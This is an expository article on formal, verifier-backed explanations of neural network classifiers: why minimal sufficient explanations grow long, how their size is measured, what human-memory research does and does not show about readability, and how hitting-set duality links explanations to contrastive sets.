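# The size of formal explanations of neural networks: why they grow too long to read and how they can be shortened

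## What a formal explanation is and how one is computed

A formal explanation of a neural network's decision is a set of facts about the input that provably guarantees the decision. Suppose a network reads a scanned digit as a 7. A formal explanation could be a list of pixels. As long as those pixels keep their present values, the network will still read a 7 however the other pixels change, within limits stated in advance. A program checks this guarantee against the network itself, without relying on samples of the network's behaviour or on human judgement of what is plausible. Researchers call the field formal explainability, or formal XAI (short for explainable AI). Formal explanations tend to be long. For a small greyscale image, the list can run to several hundred pixels, far more than a person can hold in mind.

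The idea comes from logic, where a prime implicant of a formula is a set of conditions that together make the formula true, all of which are needed. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) used prime implicants to explain single decisions of classifiers built from probability tables. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) applied them to neural networks and used a constraint solver to check them.

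### The guarantee

A classifier is a function that assigns each input one class from a fixed list. An input consists of features, such as pixels, words or the columns of a table. A neural network computes this function in layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the numbers it receives, and most layers then replace negative sums with zero (an operation called ReLU). The last layer produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the decision. The definitions below depend only on which inputs lead to which decisions, not on how the network computes them.

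The example used throughout is a classifier that accepts or rejects applications based on five yes/no features, a, b, c, d and e. A "yes" earns 4 points on a, 2 each on b and c, and 1 each on d and e, while a "no" earns nothing. The classifier accepts an application if it scores at least 4. The application to be explained has "yes" on all five features, so it scores 10 and is accepted.

Write $v$ for the input, $\kappa$ for the classifier and $\mathbb{F}$ for the set of all possible inputs. A set of features $S$ is a sufficient explanation of the decision $\kappa(v)$ if

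$$\forall x \in \mathbb{F}:\ \Big[\bigwedge_{i \in S} x_i = v_i\Big] \rightarrow \kappa(x) = \kappa(v).$$

In words, any input that agrees with $v$ on every feature in $S$ gets the same decision as $v$, whatever its other features are. Features in $S$ are fixed, and the rest are free. In the example, the total is lowest when every free feature is "no", so a set is sufficient exactly when its own points add up to 4 or more. The set {a,b} is sufficient because it has 6 points. The set {b,d} has only 3 and is not sufficient, since an application with "yes" on b and d alone gets "reject". Of the 32 possible sets, 22 are sufficient.

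The literature has several names for nearly the same thing. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, list "abductive explanation", "prime-implicant explanation" and "sufficient reason". Most writers use these names only for a set of features that stops being sufficient if any feature is removed. They call a sufficient set that may contain surplus features a "weak" abductive explanation.

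Most explanation tools in everyday use offer no such guarantee. LIME and SHAP, the two best known, score each feature's importance. LIME fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the input. SHAP approximates Shapley values, which come from a game theory rule for dividing a payoff among players. Saliency maps shade the pixels of an image by importance. With all of these methods, the decision may still change when low-scoring features change. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) mentions an explanation from a non-formal method that was consistent with both an approved and a declined loan application.

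SHAP scores can mislead even without sampling error. In *Logic-Based Explainability*, Marques-Silva (2024) computes exact SHAP scores for a three-feature model that outputs one half whenever the first feature equals 1, whatever the other two are. For an input with that value, {first feature} is a sufficient explanation and the other two features are irrelevant. But the first feature's score is 0, while the others get −0.0625 and −0.25. The score averages the effect of fixing a feature over different sets of other features already fixed. Fixing the first feature lowers the model's mean output in some of these cases and raises it in others, and here the two effects cancel. The score is correct as an average, but it is a poor guide to which features guarantee this particular output. *Verified SHAP* (2026) uses network verification to compute exact SHAP values, which guarantees that the scores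 are correct but not that the highest-scoring features are sufficient for the decision.

### Minimal and minimum explanations

The full set of features is always a sufficient explanation, because no feature is left free to change, but it doesn't show which features matter. Researchers therefore look for small sufficient sets, where "small" has two meanings that are easy to confuse.

A minimal explanation is a sufficient explanation from which no single feature can be removed without losing the guarantee. The example has four minimal explanations, {a}, {b,c}, {b,d,e} and {c,d,e}. Each has exactly 4 points, so removing any feature takes it below the threshold. The set {a,b} is sufficient but not minimal, because b can be removed. A minimum explanation is a sufficient explanation with the fewest features. In the example, {a} is the only one. Every minimum explanation is minimal, but a minimal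 explanation can be longer than the minimum, as {c,d,e} is with three features compared with one in {a}.

Testing the removal of each feature on its own is enough to show that a sufficient set $S$ is minimal, even though a set of 500 pixels has far too many subsets to check. This works because, as Marques-Silva explains, adding features to a sufficient set leaves it sufficient. If a smaller subset of $S$ were sufficient, adding back all but one of the missing features would give a sufficient set that lacks only a single feature of $S$. So if $S$ stops being sufficient whenever one feature is removed, no smaller subset of it is sufficient.

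One decision can have many minimal explanations. Shih and colleagues describe a classifier for university admissions with four yes/no features: work experience, first-time application, entrance exam and grades. A student with "yes" on all four has three minimal explanations. Work experience and grades together suffice, and so does either of two sets of three features. Shih and colleagues also trained a classifier to guess the party of members of the US Congress from 16 votes. For one Republican's record, they found 30 minimal explanations, the shortest with 9 votes. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva ran the same record through four neural networks trained on the same data and obtained minimal explanations with only 3 to 5 votes. The length of a formal explanation therefore depends on the classifier as well as the input.

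Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva compared the lengths of minimal and minimum explanations for small networks, with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons, on twelve data tables with 9 to 32 columns. On a hepatitis table with 19 columns, minimal explanations averaged 11.42 features and minimum ones 9.39. On the congressional votes table, the averages were 4.56 and 3.46. Minimum explanations took much longer to compute. With the faster of the two solvers they tried, the average time for one hepatitis explanation rose from 0.06 to 2.89 seconds, and on three of the tables the search for minimum explanations did not finish within half an hour. The researchers questioned whether the shorter explanations were worth the extra time. Their results for small tables are little evidence about images, for which no search for a minimum explanation finished within an hour, so nobody could measure the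 difference in length.

### The perturbation region

So far the free features could take any value at all. For an image this includes pictures in which the free pixels are random static, and Marques-Silva acknowledges the objection that many such inputs are not realistic. Most work on neural networks therefore states a perturbation region, the set of altered inputs that the guarantee covers. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, write it into the definition. With $\Omega(v)$ for the region around the input $v$, a set $S$ is sufficient if

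$$\forall x \in \Omega(v):\ \Big[\bigwedge_{i \in S} x_i = v_i\Big] \rightarrow \kappa(x) = \kappa(v).$$

For tables, a natural region gives each column its own interval of permitted values, as *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) does. For images, the region is usually set by a single number $\epsilon$, the most that any free pixel's brightness may change. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) develops the theory for explanations restricted to a distance $\epsilon$ and treats unrestricted explanations as a special case.

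The region directly affects the length of an explanation. Suppose the five answers in the example were numbers between 0 and 1, all currently 1, and each earned points in proportion to its value. If free features may fall all the way to 0, the minimal explanations are the four already listed. If they may fall by at most 0.7, fixing b alone is enough, because the other features are worth 8 points together and can lose at most 5.6, which leaves a score of 4.4. The minimal explanations become {a}, {b}, {c} and {d,e}. If free features may fall by at most 0.5, the score cannot drop below 5, and the empty set is a sufficient explanation. The classifier and the input are the same in all three cases, so an explanation with few features may reflect a narrow region, and two lengths are comparable only when the regions match.

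### The verifier

To show that a set $S$ is sufficient, we must prove that no input in the region that agrees with $v$ on $S$ gets a different decision. With five yes/no features, we can check this by adding up points. For a network that takes hundreds of pixels as input, we use a verifier, a program that either proves that no input in a region changes the decision or finds one that does, called a counterexample.

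Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva built their verifier by translating the whole network into constraints for a mixed integer linear programming solver, a standard tool for problems with linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. Weighted sums are linear already, so only the ReLU steps need a device. For a neuron with weighted sum $t$ and output $y$, the translation writes

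$$t = y - s, \qquad y \ge 0,\ s \ge 0, \qquad z = 1 \rightarrow y \le 0, \qquad z = 0 \rightarrow s \le 0,$$

where $s$ is an auxiliary number and $z$ is either 0 or 1. At least one of $y$ and $s$ must then be zero. A positive sum has to go into $y$ and a negative one into $s$, so $y$ equals $t$ when $t$ is positive and zero otherwise, as ReLU requires. Two further constraints complete the query: the features in $S$ have their present values, and some other class wins. If the solver finds a solution, that solution is a counterexample. If it proves that there is none, $S$ is sufficient.

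Every neuron adds one such 0-or-1 variable, and in bad cases the solver has to check a huge number of combinations of their values. Bassan and Katz (2022) point out in *Towards Formal XAI* that the verification problem is NP-complete. The running time of exact verifiers can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

Bound propagation takes less computation. It computes guaranteed upper and lower limits on the network's outputs by passing limits on its inputs through the layers. If the lower limit on the margin between the score of the predicted class and that of the highest-scoring other class is above zero, this proves that no input in the region can change the decision. The limits are usually loose, so a lower limit below zero may mean either that a counterexample exists or only that the estimate was too rough. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti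 and Urban, 2025) therefore defines a verifier with three possible results: proved, counterexample found, and inconclusive. A verifier is complete if it never returns the third result. On large networks, even a verifier that is complete in theory becomes incomplete in practice, because its users have to set a time limit.

### The deletion procedure

The basic algorithm for computing a minimal explanation starts with all features fixed and frees them one at a time. After freeing a feature, it uses a verifier to check whether the decision can change when that feature and those already freed vary. If the verifier proves that the decision cannot change, the feature stays free. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the algorithm fixes the feature again and keeps it in the explanation. The method predates the field. Marques-Silva traces it to work by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant and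 reports that some authors find it implicit in 19th-century writings.

On the five-feature example, in the order a, b, c, d, e, the procedure runs as follows.

| Feature tried | Features still fixed | Lowest possible score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | b, c, d, e | 6 | a stays free |
| b | c, d, e | 4 | b stays free |
| c | d, e | 2 | keep c |
| d | c, e | 3 | keep d |
| e | c, d | 3 | keep e |

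The result is {c,d,e}. In the reverse order, freeing e, d, c and b in turn brings the lowest possible score to 9, 8, 6 and 4, each of which is high enough to keep the decision. Freeing a as well would bring it to 0, so a stays fixed and the result is {a}. Both runs made five queries and returned a minimal explanation. The first run's explanation is longer because its first step freed a, the only feature that is sufficient for the decision by itself.

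One pass over the features is enough, because a feature that the procedure keeps cannot become removable later. For example, it kept c because {d,e} was not sufficient. Besides c, the final set contains at most d and e, so removing c from it would also leave an insufficient set. For a network with $m$ features, the procedure therefore makes $m$ verifier queries. Finding a minimum explanation, by contrast, can take a number of queries that grows exponentially with $m$.

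Each query must free the new feature together with all those already free. In the example, any one feature can safely change to "no" while the other four stay at "yes", because the score never falls below 6. Checking the five features separately and freeing each one that passed would free all five and lose the guarantee. Boumazouza and colleagues state the general rule that two features may each be irrelevant alone but critical together. The basic procedure therefore runs its checks in sequence, which makes it slow on images.

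The first experiments on neural networks already showed that computing an explanation is slow and that the result depends on the order in which pixels are tried. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva trained networks with 15 or 20 hidden neurons to tell two handwritten digits apart, such as 1 from 3, in images of 28 by 28 pixels. A minimal explanation took about 53 seconds to compute on average and kept 64 per cent of the 784 pixels, or roughly 500. Their program tried pixels from the top left corner to the bottom right. In their examples of a 1 and a 3, it freed the upper part of the image and kept the lower part, which is logically correct but gives no hint of why the digit is a 3. When the program started with the pixels far from the centre instead, it produced different explanations of the same decisions, and the pixels it kept were closer to the digit. Choosing a good order has since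 become a separate line of research.

An incomplete verifier may return an inconclusive answer, and it is then safest to keep the feature, since it hasn't been proved that it can be freed. De Palma and colleagues give an example with a small network that classifies breast tumours from nine measurements, each of which may move by up to 0.6. The verifier proves that the first five can vary together without changing the decision, so the procedure frees them. Freeing the sixth as well produces a counterexample, so the procedure keeps it. The seventh query times out, the eighth succeeds, and the ninth times out. The explanation therefore consists of the sixth, seventh and ninth measurements. It is proved sufficient, but only the sixth was kept because changing it could alter the decision, and the other two may be unnecessary. On large networks, where many queries are inconclusive, part of an explanation's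 length can therefore come from the verifier's limits rather than the network's behaviour.

### Contrastive sets

A sufficient explanation answers the question why the decision came out as it did. The opposite question is what would have to change for it to come out differently. A contrastive set is a set of features $C$ whose change alone can alter the decision:

$$\exists x \in \Omega(v):\ \Big[\bigwedge_{i \notin C} x_i = v_i\Big] \wedge \kappa(x) \ne \kappa(v).$$

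A set of features $C$ is contrastive if at least one change to the features in $C$ alters the decision while all other features keep their present values. A sufficient explanation, by contrast, guarantees the decision under every change to the features outside it. The same verifier can check both, because $C$ is contrastive exactly when the features outside $C$ are not a sufficient explanation.

In the five-feature example, the decision changes to "reject" if the score falls from 10 to 3 or less, so the features that change to "no" must be worth at least 7 points together. The contrastive sets from which no feature can be removed are {a,b,c}, {a,b,d}, {a,b,e}, {a,c,d} and {a,c,e}. For instance, if a, b and d change to "no", the remaining features c and e give a score of 3. All five sets contain a, because the other four features are worth only 6 points together.

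Every sufficient explanation shares at least one feature with every contrastive set. If the two had no feature in common, one could fix the whole explanation and still change the whole contrastive set, and the decision would be both guaranteed and altered. Bassan and Katz state a stronger result for neural networks, that the minimal explanations are exactly the sets that share a feature with every contrastive set and would fail to do so if any feature were removed. The set {a} shares a feature with all five contrastive sets. So does {b,c}, since each of the five contains b or c, and so do {b,d,e} and {c,d,e}. A feature that can alter the decision alone is a contrastive set of size one, so it must appear in every sufficient explanation. The number of such features is therefore a lower bound on the length of a sufficient explanation.

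## What explanation size measures and how length affects readers

So far, the length of an explanation has meant the number of features in it. Researchers report this number mainly to estimate how hard the explanation will be for people to read. But other measures of size can rank the same explanations differently.

### Counts, shares, files and formulas

The same explanation can look long as a count and short as a share of the input, or the reverse. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents VeriX+, a program that computes minimal explanations. For one network that reads handwritten digits, its explanations averaged about 179 pixels, or 23 per cent of the 784 in each image. For a network that judges whether a film review is positive or negative, they averaged 15 tokens (words or parts of words), less than 3 per cent of a review of more than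 500 tokens.

These averages also depend on which inputs the researchers include. Wu and colleagues left out reviews whose explanations had 50 tokens or more, which lowers the average for text. They also left out inputs whose minimal explanation is empty because no change within the perturbation region could alter the decision. In one test of a digit network, 4 per cent of the correctly classified images had empty explanations, and counting them would lower the average from 177 pixels to about 170.

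Count and share respond to different changes in the input. Wu and colleagues padded every review to 1,000 tokens before giving it to the network. Fifteen tokens are 3 per cent of a 500-token review but only 1.5 per cent of the padded input, although the reader sees the same 15 tokens. With images, the count can mislead. Doubling the resolution in each dimension replaces every pixel with four, so an explanation that covers the same area has four times as many pixels but the same share.

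A third measure is how much information it takes to write the explanation down. A rectangular block of pixels takes four numbers: the row and column of one corner, and the block's height and width. Scattered pixels take two numbers each. The table compares three imaginary explanations.

| Explanation | Pixels | Share of the image | Numbers needed to describe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A block of 10 by 20 pixels in a 28 by 28 image | 200 | 25.5% | 4 |
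| The same block at twice the resolution | 800 | 25.5% | 4 |
| 20 scattered pixels in a 28 by 28 image | 20 | 2.6% | 40 |

By count and by share, the scattered pixels are the smallest explanation. By the length of the description, they are the largest.

Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, apply a similar idea to heatmaps, pictures that colour each pixel by its influence on a decision. They compress each heatmap as a JPEG file and assume that a person can more easily make sense of a smaller file. They compared three methods on VGG-16, a standard network for classifying photographs:

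- Occlusion analysis covers up one patch of 32 by 32 pixels at a time and records how far the class score falls. Its heatmaps averaged 698 bytes.
- Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the class score back through the layers to the pixels. Its heatmaps averaged 1,828 bytes.
- Integrated gradients adds up how sensitive the score is to each pixel along a path from a reference image to the real one. Its heatmaps averaged 5,795 bytes.

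None of these methods gives a formal guarantee. Occlusion has the smallest files because its patches are coarse. A single patch contains 1,024 pixels, more than a whole handwritten digit image, but it compresses well. Samek and colleagues point out that a patch gives only a rough location and does not show which detail there mattered. A blank heatmap would compress even better, so file size is useful only together with a check that the heatmap reflects what the network does.

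Explanations written as logical formulas have a similar problem, because equivalent formulas can differ in length. Joining the four minimal explanations of the five-feature example from the previous section gives "a or (b and c) or (b and d and e) or (c and d and e)", in which features appear nine times. They appear only seven times in the equivalent formula "a or (b and c) or (d and e and (b or c))". For a reader who knows how many points each feature earns, "at least 4 points" is shorter than either.

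### The number of explanations

A short explanation may be one of many for the same decision. In the five-feature example, {a} shows that a "yes" on a is enough for acceptance. A reader who sees only this set may conclude that the "yes" on a was also necessary, but b and c would have been enough without it. To avoid this mistake, the reader needs at least one of the other minimal explanations. To know every way the application could have passed, the reader needs all four, which contain nine items in total.

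Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, construct an extreme case. A classifier reads $n$ yes/no features and outputs the last one. The only possible inputs are those in which the last feature is "yes" exactly when at least $\lfloor n/2 \rfloor$ of the others are (half of $n$, rounded down). An explanation has to guarantee the decision only for these inputs. If every feature is "yes", the last feature by itself is a minimal explanation. So is every set of $\lfloor n/2 \rfloor$ other features, because they force the last one to be "yes". With 21 features, the decision has one minimal explanation with a single feature and 184,756 with ten.

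To fix this, Cooper and Amgoud compare explanations by coverage, the set of possible inputs to which each explanation applies. The last feature alone covers every input that any of the ten-feature sets covers, and others too, so they discard the ten-feature sets as superfluous. Without this step, a program that returns any minimal explanation could return one of the 184,756 long ones, and its user could not tell from the output that a single feature was enough.

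### Size as a measurement of the network

Explanation size can be informative even if nobody reads the explanation. Wu and colleagues took a network trained only to read handwritten digits and gave it 300 digits, 300 small photographs and 300 traffic signs, with the photographs and signs cropped to the size of the digits and converted to grey. Explanations of the network's decisions tended to be larger for the photographs and signs than for the digits. On a scale where 50 per cent is no better than guessing and 100 per cent is perfect separation, explanation size scored 93 per cent at separating photographs from digits and 98 per cent at separating traffic signs from digits. The network's confidence in its decisions separated them less well.

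The pattern was similar in a second digit network, whose explanations averaged 177 pixels for correct decisions and 399 for wrong ones. A large explanation can therefore be a warning that the input is unfamiliar or the decision is wrong. A program can check the size by counting pixels, so the explanation doesn't need to be understandable to a person.

### The argument from human memory

The usual argument for short explanations is that people can hold only a few items in mind at once, while a formal explanation often lists hundreds, so people cannot use it. Marques-Silva argues along these lines in the 2024 survey *Logic-Based Explainability*, which calls the cognitive limits of human decision-makers well known and adds that formal explanations can be significantly larger than a person can understand. The pixel counts above support the claim about length. For the claim about cognitive limits,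 the survey cites only Miller's 1956 paper, *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*.

Miller reviewed experiments on three tasks. One was absolute judgment, in which a person identifies stimuli presented one at a time. Listeners who identified tones by number never confused two or three tones and rarely confused four, but they made frequent mistakes with five or more. Miller expressed the limit in bits, where one bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options. However many tones the experimenter used, the answers carried at most about 2.5 bits, enough to identify one of about six tones ($2^{2.5} \approx 6$). Across qualities such as loudness, saltiness and the length of a line, the limit averaged 2.6 bits, or about 6.5 categories, and ranged from 3 to 15 categories. It was much higher for stimuli that differed in several ways at once. When tones varied in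 six respects, including pitch, loudness and duration, listeners could distinguish about 150.

In tests of immediate memory, people who heard a list could repeat about nine binary digits or about five one-syllable English words. A word drawn from a list of 1,000 carries about ten times as much information as a binary digit, so if information were the limit, people should have managed only about one word. Miller concluded that immediate memory is limited by the number of familiar units, or "chunks", and hardly at all by how much information each contains. The psychologist Sidney Smith practised grouping binary digits and renaming each group as a single number, and could then repeat about 40 digits.

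In the remaining task, people reported how many dots had flashed on a screen for a fifth of a second. They made no errors with up to five or six dots and had to estimate larger numbers. A figure near seven appears in all three tasks, but Miller called it "a fundamental mistake" to treat the tasks as aspects of one process. At the end of the paper, he suspected that the recurring sevens were only "a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence".

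None of these tasks resembles reading an explanation on a page or screen, where readers can look at the items for as long as they need and go back to them. In *The magical number seven, plus or minus two*, the information designer Edward Tufte (2003) argues that experiments on memorising unrelated, dull items don't justify limiting lists on slides and web pages to seven entries. The article also reproduces a letter from Miller to Mark Halpern, an editor whose director had restricted lists in technical documents to seven or at most nine items. Miller replied that the limits on judgment and recall had nothing to do with "a person's capacity to comprehend printed text".

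People can use an explanation with hundreds of items for some purposes, and Miller's paper does not show otherwise. For example, an auditor can scan 200 items to check whether an explanation of a loan decision cites the applicant's postcode.

Other purposes are harder, because the items in a minimal explanation guarantee the decision only together, whereas each entry in a telephone book is useful by itself. A reader who wants to know what the items have in common, or why together they are enough, has to relate many of them to one another, and memory may well limit that. Long explanations therefore plausibly take more effort and make patterns harder to see. Measuring how much more effort they take would require reading experiments, and Miller's paper contains none.

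### Experiments on reading explanations

*How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) reports an experiment that measured this effort directly. People saw an input, an output and an explanation, and had to judge whether the output was consistent with the other two. The researchers varied the explanation's size, the number of new concepts it introduced and how often it repeated terms. Every kind of added complexity made people slower and less satisfied with the explanation.

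Extra lines and new concepts slowed people more than longer lines or repeated terms did. Counting features therefore doesn't capture differences in reading time between explanations that have the same number of terms but arrange them differently.

To the researchers' surprise, people worked faster when a new concept was embedded in the explanation than when it was defined separately, and they also preferred the embedded form. In the five-feature example, the separate form might read, "An application is solid if b and c are both 'yes'. Accept solid applications." The embedded form would be, "Accept applications in which b and c are both 'yes'." Replacing many features with a few newly named units shortens an explanation, but readers have to learn the names, so some of the time saved may be lost.

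*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) extended the work to three tasks. People had to predict the output from an explanation and an input, check a suggested output, or decide whether a suggested output would still be correct after the input changed. The effects were consistent across tasks, performance measures and subject areas, so the earlier result is less likely to be peculiar to one task.

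Predicting the outcome after a change is the task closest to the purpose of a sufficient explanation. Suppose a reader knows that {b,c} is sufficient for accepting the application in the five-feature example. If d changes to "no", the reader can tell that the application is still accepted. If b changes to "no", the reader can't tell from {b,c} alone. The application would still be accepted because of a, but only a reader who also had the explanation {a} would know that, so a second explanation can help more with this task than a shorter one.

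The experiments support the view that longer explanations are harder for people to use, but the difficulty grows gradually, and the results don't suggest a cut-off at seven items. The experiments also used explanations that people read line by line, in which each term has a meaning. The 2018 paper leaves open whether the trade-offs for new concepts change when the input has a very large number of dimensions, as images usually do. A highlighted region of 200 pixels is also a different kind of object from a rule with 200 conditions, so reading times for one may be a poor guide to reading times for the other.

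### Pixels, shapes and vocabulary

People see shapes in a highlighted image rather than reading it pixel by pixel. Two hundred neighbouring pixels may form one stroke of a digit, while twenty scattered pixels may look like specks of dust. Miller's account of chunks suggests why. People who repeated five words also repeated about 15 speech sounds, but they remembered the words, because long practice had made words into familiar units. A stroke may be a familiar unit in the same way, but this is an analogy from spoken lists to pictures, and only a test with viewers could confirm it. A program also can't simply count chunks instead of pixels, since Miller admitted that psychologists were "not very definite" about what a chunk is.

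Even a compact region may need interpretation. In one of the examples that Wu and colleagues give, the image shows a handwritten 2, and the explanation has 137 pixels. Many of them are black background pixels near the centre, and the researchers point out that turning such pixels white can change the decision to 8. The highlighted area therefore doesn't trace the 2. It marks part of the empty space that distinguishes a 2 from an 8, and a viewer who expects to see the digit's outline could find it puzzling until someone mentions the 8. (The guarantee itself covers only brightness changes of up to 5 per cent.)

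An explanation with fewer pixels sometimes also has a clearer shape. For a sign with a 30 mph speed limit, an earlier version of the program gave an explanation of 276 pixels, and VeriX+ gave one of 117, almost all of them in the central area that contains the number. But a pixel count doesn't measure how close together the pixels are. An explanation with 116 pixels spread across the whole sign would count as smaller than one with 117 pixels around the number.

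Length also matters little if the reader doesn't know the terms. Coste-Marquis and Marquis, in *From Explanations to Intelligible Explanations*, describe a patient with blurred vision who expects to hear that the cause is myopia. The doctor instead suspects Marfan syndrome. With only one item, this explanation is as short as possible, but the patient has never heard of the disease.

Their solution is to derive from the explanation every consequence that the patient's own vocabulary can express. Suppose the patient understands "myopia", "blurred vision" and "hereditary disease". The doctor's knowledge includes two rules:

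- Marfan syndrome causes blurred vision and an unusual thumb sign, and is hereditary.
- Myopia causes blurred vision and is not hereditary.

(The example simplifies the rule about myopia.) Marfan syndrome implies that the patient has blurred vision and a hereditary disease. Since myopia is not hereditary in this example, it also implies that the patient does not have myopia. The new explanation has three items instead of one and contains less information, but the patient can understand it because it omits the thumb sign, for which the patient has no word. Coste-Marquis and Marquis accept that the size, structure and number of explanations all affect how well people understand them, but their example shows that an explanation can do well on all three and still be useless to its reader.

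### Whether smaller is better

Researchers who compute formal explanations disagree about how much size should count. Boumazouza and colleagues call it "the only metric" for comparing explanations. They argue that the verifier guarantees that every formal explanation is faithful to the network, so explanations can differ only in size. They consider a smaller explanation "strictly better, provided it remains sufficient". Wu and colleagues also compare their explanations by size, but acknowledge there is no consensus on whether it is the most appropriate measure of quality. They suggest assessments with people as an alternative.

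As a claim about the strength of the guarantee, the position of Boumazouza and colleagues has a sound basis. If one sufficient set contains another, the smaller set is better in a precise sense, because it guarantees the decision for every input that the larger set covers and for others as well. The comparison is less simple when neither set contains the other. Suppose feature $i$ has $d_i$ possible values and every combination of values can occur. An explanation $S$ then covers the following fraction of all inputs:

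$$\prod_{i \in S} \frac{1}{d_i}.$$

With yes/no features, each additional item in an explanation halves the fraction of inputs it covers. In the five-feature example, {a} covers half of all inputs, {b,c} a quarter and {c,d,e} an eighth, so fewer items mean wider coverage. This is not always true when features have different numbers of values. An explanation that fixes one feature with 100 possible values covers only a hundredth of the inputs, far less than one that fixes three yes/no features. Nearly all pixels have the same permitted range, so for images the number of items is a reasonable measure of how much the guarantee covers.

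Even with yes/no features, the shorter explanation isn't better for every purpose just because it covers more inputs. The set {b,c} guarantees acceptance even if the answer on a is "no", a case {a} doesn't cover. An applicant who is about to lose the "yes" on a would learn more from {b,c}, although it is longer and covers fewer inputs.

The evidence doesn't show that a smaller explanation is "strictly better" for readers. The experiments on reading give some reason to prefer fewer lines when everything else is equal, but two formal explanations of the same decision may also differ in shape, familiarity and how fully they answer the reader's question. Samek and colleagues describe a more direct test, which is to choose the task the explanation is meant to help with and measure whether people do it better with the explanation than without it. They add that such tests are hard to set up. Counting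 pixels is easy once a program has computed the explanation, which may be one reason why pixel count remains the standard measure.

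## Why the smallest sufficient explanation of a deep network can be large

The deletion procedure can return a longer explanation than necessary, as it did with {c,d,e} in the five-feature example. A better search would find a shorter one. For other decisions, no short explanation exists because the evidence is spread over so many features that no small group determines the decision.

### Evidence spread over many features

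Consider a classifier that reads 100 yes/no votes and accepts an application if at least $t$ of them are "yes". Suppose all 100 votes are "yes", so the classifier accepts. A set of votes is sufficient exactly when it contains at least $t$ votes, because every vote outside it may turn to "no". Every minimal explanation, including the minimum one, therefore has exactly $t$ votes. The shortest explanation has 10 votes when $t = 10$ and 90 when $t = 90$. In the latter case there are about 17 trillion minimal explanations, all of the same length, so trying the votes in another order cannot give a shorter one.

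The two decisions also differ in how easily they change. With $t = 90$, the classifier rejects the application once 11 votes turn to "no". With $t = 10$, it takes 91. In general, rejection takes $101 - t$ changes, so the length of the explanation and the number of changes add up to 101. A decision that fewer changes can reverse therefore has a longer explanation.

This depends on keeping the input fixed while the threshold changes. If the threshold stays at 50, an application with 51 "yes" votes is much closer to rejection than one with 100, yet both have minimum explanations of 50 votes. The extra "yes" votes don't shorten the explanation, because the guarantee must hold even if every vote outside the explanation changes to "no".

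They do help when the perturbation region is narrower, as it usually is for images. Suppose each vote is a number between 0 and 1, the total must be at least 60, and a free vote may fall by at most 0.5. If every vote is 1, the total can fall by 40, so 80 votes can be free and the explanation has 20. If every vote is 0.9, the total can fall by only 30, and the explanation has 40. At 0.7 it has 80. For $m$ features that can each lower the score by $w$, and a score that is $M$ above the threshold, a sufficient explanation $S$ has to satisfy

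$$|S| \ge m - \frac{M}{w}.$$

The formula is only a rough guide to real images, because a neural network isn't a simple sum and the input pixels don't all have the same effect. But it does show how a network that uses a little evidence from each of several hundred pixels can have long explanations, especially when the decision is close.

The extreme case is parity, where the classifier accepts if the number of "yes" votes is even. Changing any single vote changes the decision, so the only sufficient explanation for any input is the full set of 100 votes. This rule fits in one short sentence, so a long explanation does not prove that the rule is complicated. A rule that requires all 100 votes to be "yes" also needs all 100 to explain an acceptance, but a single "no" explains a rejection.

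### Explanations as hitting sets

The same principle accounts for the length in all of these examples. A set of features $S$ is sufficient exactly when it contains at least one feature from every contrastive set:

$$S \text{ is sufficient} \iff S \cap C \ne \emptyset \ \text{ for every contrastive set } C.$$

One direction is already familiar: if a sufficient explanation missed a contrastive set, the decision would be both guaranteed and altered.

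For the other direction, suppose that $S$ is not sufficient. Then the region contains an input $x$ that agrees with the original input $v$ on $S$ and gets a different decision. Let $C$ be the set of features on which $x$ and $v$ differ. Changing only these features alters the decision, so $C$ is contrastive, and none of its features is in $S$. Therefore, any set that is not sufficient shares no features with at least one contrastive set.

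A hitting set contains at least one member of every set in a collection. A minimal explanation is a hitting set that stops being one if any feature is removed, and the minimum explanation is the smallest hitting set. The argument makes no assumption about the classifier or the shape of the region, so it applies to a deep network classifying an image as well as to a short table.

Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, derived this result from Raymond Reiter's 1980s theorem on diagnosing faults. They also proved the reverse, that the minimal contrastive sets are the minimal hitting sets of the explanations. Researchers who study functions of yes/no inputs knew a closely related result. Ben-David, Hatami and Tal (2016), in *Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates*, prove it in a few lines, calling a sufficient explanation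 a "certificate".

We can also use this result to derive the minimal explanations from the minimal contrastive sets. In the five-feature example, {a} hits all five minimal contrastive sets. An explanation without a must hit the pairs left when a is removed from those sets, which are {b,c}, {b,d}, {b,e}, {c,d} and {c,e}. The set {b,c} hits them all. An explanation that also leaves out b must contain c, d and e, and one that leaves out c instead must contain b, d and e. The only minimal explanations are therefore {a}, {b,c}, {c,d,e} and {b,d,e}.

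The method can also reveal missing explanations. Ignatiev and colleagues use a textbook example in which a small decision tree predicts whether someone will read or skip a text. The person skips long texts and reads short ones, except short follow-ups by unknown authors. For a short, new text by a known author, they give "short and new" as the only minimal explanation. But the minimal contrastive sets are {length} and {newness, author}, because a short text is skipped only if it is both a follow-up and by an unknown author. These sets have a second minimal hitting set, "short and by a known author", which is also a valid explanation.

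Marques-Silva states a related result in an overview of the field, that a feature belongs to some minimal explanation exactly when it belongs to some minimal contrastive set. So if a pixel is not in any minimal set of pixels whose change can alter the decision, it never appears in a minimal explanation, however long that explanation is.

### How sensitivity makes explanations long

A sufficient explanation must include every pixel that can change the decision by itself, so an image with 150 such pixels has no sufficient explanation with fewer than 150 pixels. Bassan and Katz cite "one-pixel attacks", in which changing a single pixel makes a network misclassify a photograph, as evidence that such pixels exist even for large networks.

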